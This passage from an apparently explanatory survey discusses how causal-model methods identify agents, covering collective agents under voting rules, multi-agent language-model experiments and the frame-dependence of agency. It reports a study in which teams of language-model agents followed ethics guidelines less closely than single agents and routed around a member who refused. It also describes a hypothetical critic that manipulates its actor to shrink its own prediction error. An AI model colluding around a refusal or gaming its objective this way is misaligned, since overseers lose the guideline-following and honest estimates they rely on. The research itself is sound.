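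|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. A sum of citizens' utilities has the form assumed for countries, so the one-agent model is correct by construction and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The median vote is a better test because the model was not guaranteed to fit it.

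Under the third rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Once this dictator is drawn, the country pursues the dictator's utility perfectly, so the poor result does not mean that the country acts incoherently. The model does poorly because it predicts the same level for a country whoever the dictator is. A model that included the dictator's identity could do much better.

The simulation shows that collective agency can be a matter of degree and depends on how a group combines its members' choices. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that citizens are perfectly rational and chose the form of the countries' utility, so the simulation is not evidence that groups of AI systems become agents. They propose applying the method to language models but have not done so.

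#### Groups of language models

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose beliefs and motives differ from their members'. It leaves open how much copies of one language model can gain from working together. Two experiments are relevant here, though neither tests for a collective objective.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of the same model on 12 business tasks. The teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's behaviour guidelines less closely. In the consultancy tasks, single Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher with refusals excluded. When one team member refused to take part, the others stopped emailing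 it and carried on.

A team can therefore behave in ways that tests of its members would not predict. The researchers attribute this gap largely to members who worked on narrow sub-problems and lost sight of the wider ethical constraints. This explanation does not require a team objective. Researchers could test for one by changing which proposals would serve the client and checking whether the team's joint behaviour adapts as a single agent's would, including when members must change roles.

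*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for coordination in a guessing game. Ten agents each named a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth, so they needed to take on different roles. Giving the agents personas made the differences between them stable. When agents with personas were also told to think about what the others might do, their contributions complemented each other and served the shared goal.

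Riedl measured integration by how much better the agents' guesses predicted the group's future when considered together than separately. Because the experiment intervened on the prompts, it shows that prompts can make a group more integrated. But integration is not the same as having an objective, and Riedl had supplied the goal.

### Agents that the discovery procedure miscounts

The theorem behind the discovery algorithms does not cover agents that share a utility or agents that affect their own utility only through another agent's reaction. Kenton and colleagues show what goes wrong in each case.

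In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot share one utility, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot has to infer them from the human's actions. Each makes two decisions. The algorithm's last step groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it assigns all four to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think that the mechanised graph is correct and that the mistake is in this last step. One possible remedy is to check for loops among the decision rules. If the human's rule and the robot's rule depend on each other, they probably belong to different agents, because a single agent with a good enough memory would have no such loop.

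An example adapted from Jørgensen and colleagues shows why the number of agents matters. A human and a robot are carrying a table. The outcome is worth 1 to them if both go left, 2 if both go right, and nothing if they go different ways. When both are going left, neither can do better by changing direction alone, so they may stay with the worse option. A single agent controlling both would always go right. The pair is therefore not a collective agent under best response, even though they have the same goal. If each instead chose on the assumption that the other would adapt, which Jørgensen and colleagues call *first-mover rationality*, both would go right and the one-agent model would fit.

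In the second case, the algorithm misses an agent altogether. Suppose a teacher sets an exam and cares only about how much a student studies. The student has to study before seeing the exam, but knows from earlier years how hard this teacher's exams are. The exam affects the student's utility, and the student's studying affects the teacher's:

$$\text{Exam} \to \text{Student's utility} \leftarrow \text{Study} \to \text{Teacher's utility}$$

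No path leads from the exam to the teacher's utility. The teacher's *policy* does affect that utility, because the student adapts to a reputation for hard exams. But the algorithm holds the student's policy fixed while it tests the teacher's, so no exam is better than another for the teacher. It therefore labels the exam and the teacher's utility as chance variables and does not identify the teacher as an agent. Kenton and colleagues leave open which systems learn to use this kind of influence.

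The critic in an actor-critic system could also reduce its prediction error by influencing the actor. Suppose that going left always earns 0.5, while going right earns 1 in 70% of rounds and 0 otherwise. An accurate critic sends the actor right, where the squared error of its predictions averages 0.21. If the critic scored right at only 0.4, the actor would go left, and the critic's predictions for the action taken would have no error. An ordinary critic fits its scores to past rewards and ignores their effect on the actor. A critic that learned to exploit this effect would make the pair pursue predictable rewards instead of high ones, and the coarse diagram would no longer be valid.

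### Does agency depend on the frame?

In all these cases, where one agent ends and another begins depends on what the modeller puts in the graph. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
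| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. The models are compatible because people choose what kind of thermometer to make so that it reads correctly, and they draw blueprints to get that kind.

In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper, Kenton expected, without proof, that merging variables could change how many agents a model contains and which variables count as decisions, but not whether it contains an agent at all. Ryan Carey, who helped develop the incentive tests, was more doubtful. He thought that questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy may have no objectively right answer, and that the definition mainly makes clear how hard it is to identify agents.

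Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue for a stronger conclusion. They start from an account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They then argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer:

- *Individuality.* Someone has to draw a boundary around the agent. If a person feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the world. The same choice arises with a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, since the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers.
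- *Source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not cause its own fall. To make this distinction in a causal model, we need a set of variables, and Kenton and colleagues accept that a different set can give a different answer.
- *Goals.* Some goal fits any behaviour, so we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful.
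- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which we could call adaptation. We could also say that it never adapts, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of it is relative to a *reference frame* made up of these four choices. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

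The premises are convincing as claims that an observer has to choose something, but they do not imply Abel and colleagues' further claim that the choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet physicists who use different frames agree about whether two cars will collide. The evidence for the first premise is similar. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) shows that moving the boundary generally changes the optimal values a learner is supposed to estimate, while many algorithms behave identically wherever the observer draws it.

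Some frames can also predict the effects of interventions better than others. Abel and colleagues, inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame. The three actor-critic diagrams provide a test. In each case below, the mouse has been going right, and the actor has time to adapt.

| Intervention | What the mouse does | Critic-only diagram | Coarse diagram | Two-agent diagram |
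|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves to the left | Goes left | Right | Left | Left |
| Someone swaps the critic's scores and fixes them | Goes left | Right | No prediction | Left |
| Someone fixes the critic's old scores, then moves the cheese | Goes right | Right | No prediction | Right |

The critic-only diagram gives wrong predictions because it treats the actor's policy as fixed. The two-agent diagram is always right. The coarse diagram is right wherever it applies and has fewer variables, so it is the better choice for someone who will never change the critic. The two-agent and coarse diagrams differ in how many agents they contain, but their predictions about the mouse's behavior never conflict. The number of agents in this case therefore depends on the frame, but the critic-only diagram is wrong in any frame.

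*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a consistency check instead of a comparison of predictions. A system passes if its physical workings are consistent with an agent that has beliefs about a partially observed decision problem and acts optimally on them. This gives a definite answer once someone has specified the problem. But a problem with one hidden state and a constant reward would presumably fit any system, so consistency alone is not enough to choose the frame.

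Prediction does not always select one diagram either, because which diagram predicts best depends on which interventions matter to the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard would take this as further support for their view that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder. For a deployed system, though, practical facts limit the choice. The actor can choose actions without the critic, so developers may deploy it alone with frozen weights. If the cheese then moves to the left, the mouse cannot adapt and keeps going right. The coarse diagram was correct for the actor and critic together in training, but someone who applied it to the deployed actor would expect the mouse to go left.
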